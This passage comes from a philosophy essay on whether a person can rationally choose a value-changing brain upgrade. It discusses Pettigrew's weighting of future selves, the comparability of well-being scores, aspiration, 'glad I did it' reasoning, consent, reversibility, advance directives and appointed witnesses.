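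Pettigrew applies this to Fernando, who can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires. Fernando wants to sign now, but expects that in retirement he will prefer to keep the money for his children. The values he will have in retirement are distant from his current ones, so Pettigrew concludes that Fernando can discount them and sign.

The rule offers some protection against devices that make their users love them. Suppose a more powerful upgrade would make the future Ruth score her life at 40, but would also make her so alien that the present Ruth gives that score a weight of only 0.15. The total is then (0.85 × 4) + (0.15 × 40) = 9.4, and Ruth should decline. But the more a future self disagrees with the present one, the less weight her score gets. That is reasonable if the device has simply made her enthusiastic, but less so if she disagrees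 because she has learned something.

### Whether the scores can be compared

The example also assumes that the upgraded Ruth's 18 is on the same scale as the present Ruth's 10, a problem R. A. Briggs raised in 2015. If the new Ruth is just more excitable, her 18 might be 9 on the old scale, and then no weighting could make the upgrade better than staying. The two scales also need the same zero point, as well as units of the same size. If the new Ruth's scores were all 5 points too high, her 18 should be 13, and with equal weights the upgrade would score 8.5 instead of 11.

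One way to match the scales is to set everybody's worst possible outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this because people could then raise the value of a lemon ice cream merely by imagining worse tortures. He proposes comparing differences instead. For example, someone who has become a police officer might judge that her liking for the job has grown by as much as she used to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Two such comparisons are enough to match the units and the zeros.

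This comparison seems possible for someone who clearly remembers how she used to feel. But Ruth has to make it before the operation, when she can only guess how she will feel afterwards. After the operation, she would be relying on her memory of her old feelings, and the operation might have altered that memory.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that the method treats future selves like other people whose votes have to be counted. That description is fair, but treating a future self as another person may make more sense for Ruth after the upgrade than for Ruth next week.

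Pettigrew himself describes another problem, which is that the method can give opposite advice about the same decision depending on how finely he describes the outcomes. In his example, he is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. If he considers only whether he becomes her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he separates the case in which Sophie is an introvert from the case in which she is an extrovert, and allows for how his values would change as he got to know her, adopting scores 0. His remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves would ever care about. Ruth can't do this, because the point of the upgrade is that she would care about things she can't yet think of.

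### Small steps and aspiration

People often change their lives without making any such calculation. In 2006 Edna Ullmann-Margalit described how they drift into big changes through small steps, and see only afterwards that the steps amounted to a major decision. She doubted that anyone could make such decisions by maximising expected utility, but thought people could make them reasonably by avoiding sudden breaks and keeping the option to turn back. For example, a couple who are unsure about marriage can live together first.

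So small steps can make a change safer, but they can also make it harder to notice. Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic that sells a bundle called Merge, which gradually transfers a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. A customer who could stop after the first year would be safer than one who had it all done overnight. But if she considered each month's transfer only on its own, she might never ask whether she wanted to live in the cloud. And since each step changes the person who judges the next one, approving every step doesn't amount to approving the whole change.

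Callard's own account, from 2018, concerns people who deliberately move towards new values. People who take a course in wine appreciation don't yet value what connoisseurs value, but have a vague idea that something there is worth valuing. Callard calls the reasons that guide such people proleptic, meaning that the reasons are provisional and anticipate others that these people will understand better later.

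Ruth could approach the upgrade this way by first spending a year working with people who track outbreaks, to find out whether population medicine begins to interest her. If it did, she would be acting partly on a value she had started to acquire for herself, and the surgery would be a less abrupt change. If it bored her, she would have learned that without having the surgery. Aspiration doesn't guarantee that the new values are good, since recruits to a cult also work sincerely towards values they only half understand. But it would give her many chances to notice that something is wrong, while an implant that installed the new interest overnight would give her none.

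### Being glad afterwards

The clinic may tell Ruth that she will be glad she did it. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires*, warns against inferring from later gladness that a choice is right. In a related case that Pettigrew discusses, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, without that risk. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she didn't wait, but that future gladness is a poor reason not to wait.

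Pettigrew thinks the reasoning should depend on how much the later self values the life she has, rather than on whether she prefers it to the one she gave up. Suppose the upgraded Ruth would score her new life at 8 and her old one at 2. She would be glad she had the upgrade, but if she had stayed as she was, she would have been glad about that too. With equal weights, the upgrade would score only 6, against 10 for staying.

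This also weakens the testimony of early customers, because a 95 per cent satisfaction rate might show only that the upgrade makes people satisfied with it. Pettigrew discusses a similar fault in a test that judges "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without forcing them, by whether people approve of them afterwards. People may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Regret is more informative, since a customer who regrets the upgrade does so despite any tendency it has to make her like it.

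### Consent to treatment

Doctors already have to ask patients to consent to treatments that may change their mood, personality or values. If the doctor mentions these possible changes along with bleeding and infection, informed consent protects a patient from being changed without her knowledge. But she decides using her current values, and her consent doesn't settle whether her earlier or later wishes should count if those values change.

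The Dutch patient who became manic after deep brain stimulation is a real example. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and his colleagues reported that no setting controlled the man's Parkinson's disease without making him manic. He could move with the stimulator on but wasn't competent to decide about his care, while with it off he was competent but severely disabled. His doctors asked him while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric ward. He had already experienced both conditions, so he had the information that Paul says people usually lack. But if he had chosen to leave it off, his doctors would have had to follow that decision, even though he might have protested when the stimulator was on.

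In 2011 Katherine MacLean and her colleagues reported that a high dose of psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms, could increase openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination. In volunteers who had a mystical experience on the drug, openness was still higher than before more than a year later. William Smith and Dominic Sisti have argued that patients should be told about such changes before they agree to psychedelic therapy. Telling them protects their right to refuse, but a patient who wants to stop an hour after taking the drug can't stop its effects, and may only be able to ask for reassurance or sedation.

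The altered Ruth may also ask for something she hadn't agreed to. A sensible precaution is to let patients narrow their consent during a session but not widen it. Ruth could then turn her implant down whenever she liked, but turn it up only after some time with it off. This rule would sometimes block a sound decision by the altered Ruth in order to guard against unsound ones.

### Trial periods and ways back

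A trial period would help with Paul's first difficulty, because after a month with the upgrade Ruth would know something of what it was like. It wouldn't help with the second, because the upgrade would already have changed the Ruth who decided whether to keep it. If she decided with it off, she would be closer to the original Ruth, but she might also be miserable at having just lost extraordinary abilities. She could agree beforehand to decide twice, once with the upgrade on and once with it off, and to keep it only if she said yes both times. But if the upgraded Ruth refused to switch it off, the clinic would have to force her or abandon the trial.

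If the upgrade is reversible, Ruth can give it up at any time, not only during a trial period. But removing the device may not undo its effects. If surgeons took it out after ten years, Ruth would still have ten years of memories, friendships and work that made sense only to the upgraded woman. Rita Leggett's grief after surgeons removed her seizure-warning device shows that going back can be a serious loss. If the upgraded Ruth wanted to stay as she was, restoring her old values would transform her again, this time against her will.

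### Binding a later self

Ruth could write an advance directive telling her doctors to remove the upgrade if she stops treating strays, whatever she says at the time. In a survey that Tania Gergel and her colleagues published in 2021, 82 per cent of 565 people with bipolar disorder favoured similar directives, which would let doctors treat them during an episode even if they refused. Most of those in favour said that illness distorted their thinking.

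Such a directive protects a person's settled wishes from a temporary state. When she recovers, she can say whether the doctors did the right thing and change the document. The upgraded Ruth may never return to her earlier values, in which case she could never approve what was done while holding those values.

Dementia is a closer comparison, because the change is usually permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the change has produced a different person, holding her to instructions written before it is like holding her to a stranger's. In 2016, a doctor in the Netherlands ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, based on a written request she had made earlier. She had been sedated without her knowledge, and when she tried to get up, her family held her down. The courts cleared the doctor, and in 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors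 may sometimes act on such a request when the patient can no longer express her will.

Ruth's directive would be harder to defend, because the woman resisting it could argue back and might know far more than the Ruth who wrote it. Pettigrew's rule supports Fernando's charity but may not support Ruth's directive, because she would be binding her later self to brain surgery rather than to giving away some money. A more modest directive could put some money into a fund for strays before the operation, which would protect part of what she values without requiring anyone to operate on an unwilling patient.

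### Witnesses

Ruth could also name people who knew her before the upgrade and have no financial interest in it, such as her sister and a doctor from another hospital. They would keep a record of what she said she cared about, talk to her at fixed intervals, and tell her if her reasons no longer made sense to them. She would then not have to rely only on her own altered judgement or on the clinic's.

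But witnesses have values too, and Tobia's experiments suggest that these would affect their judgement. Ruth's sister might simply miss the woman who used to ring about strays. And if Ruth explained her new priorities and the witnesses couldn't follow, they wouldn't know whether she had become confused or had understood something beyond them.

If the witnesses had no power, the upgraded Ruth could disregard what they said. If they could order the upgrade's removal, she would depend on the judgment of people who might understand her less each year. They could instead have the power to delay any further change for a few months. She would lose some time, but because of that power she would have to keep explaining herself to her sister.
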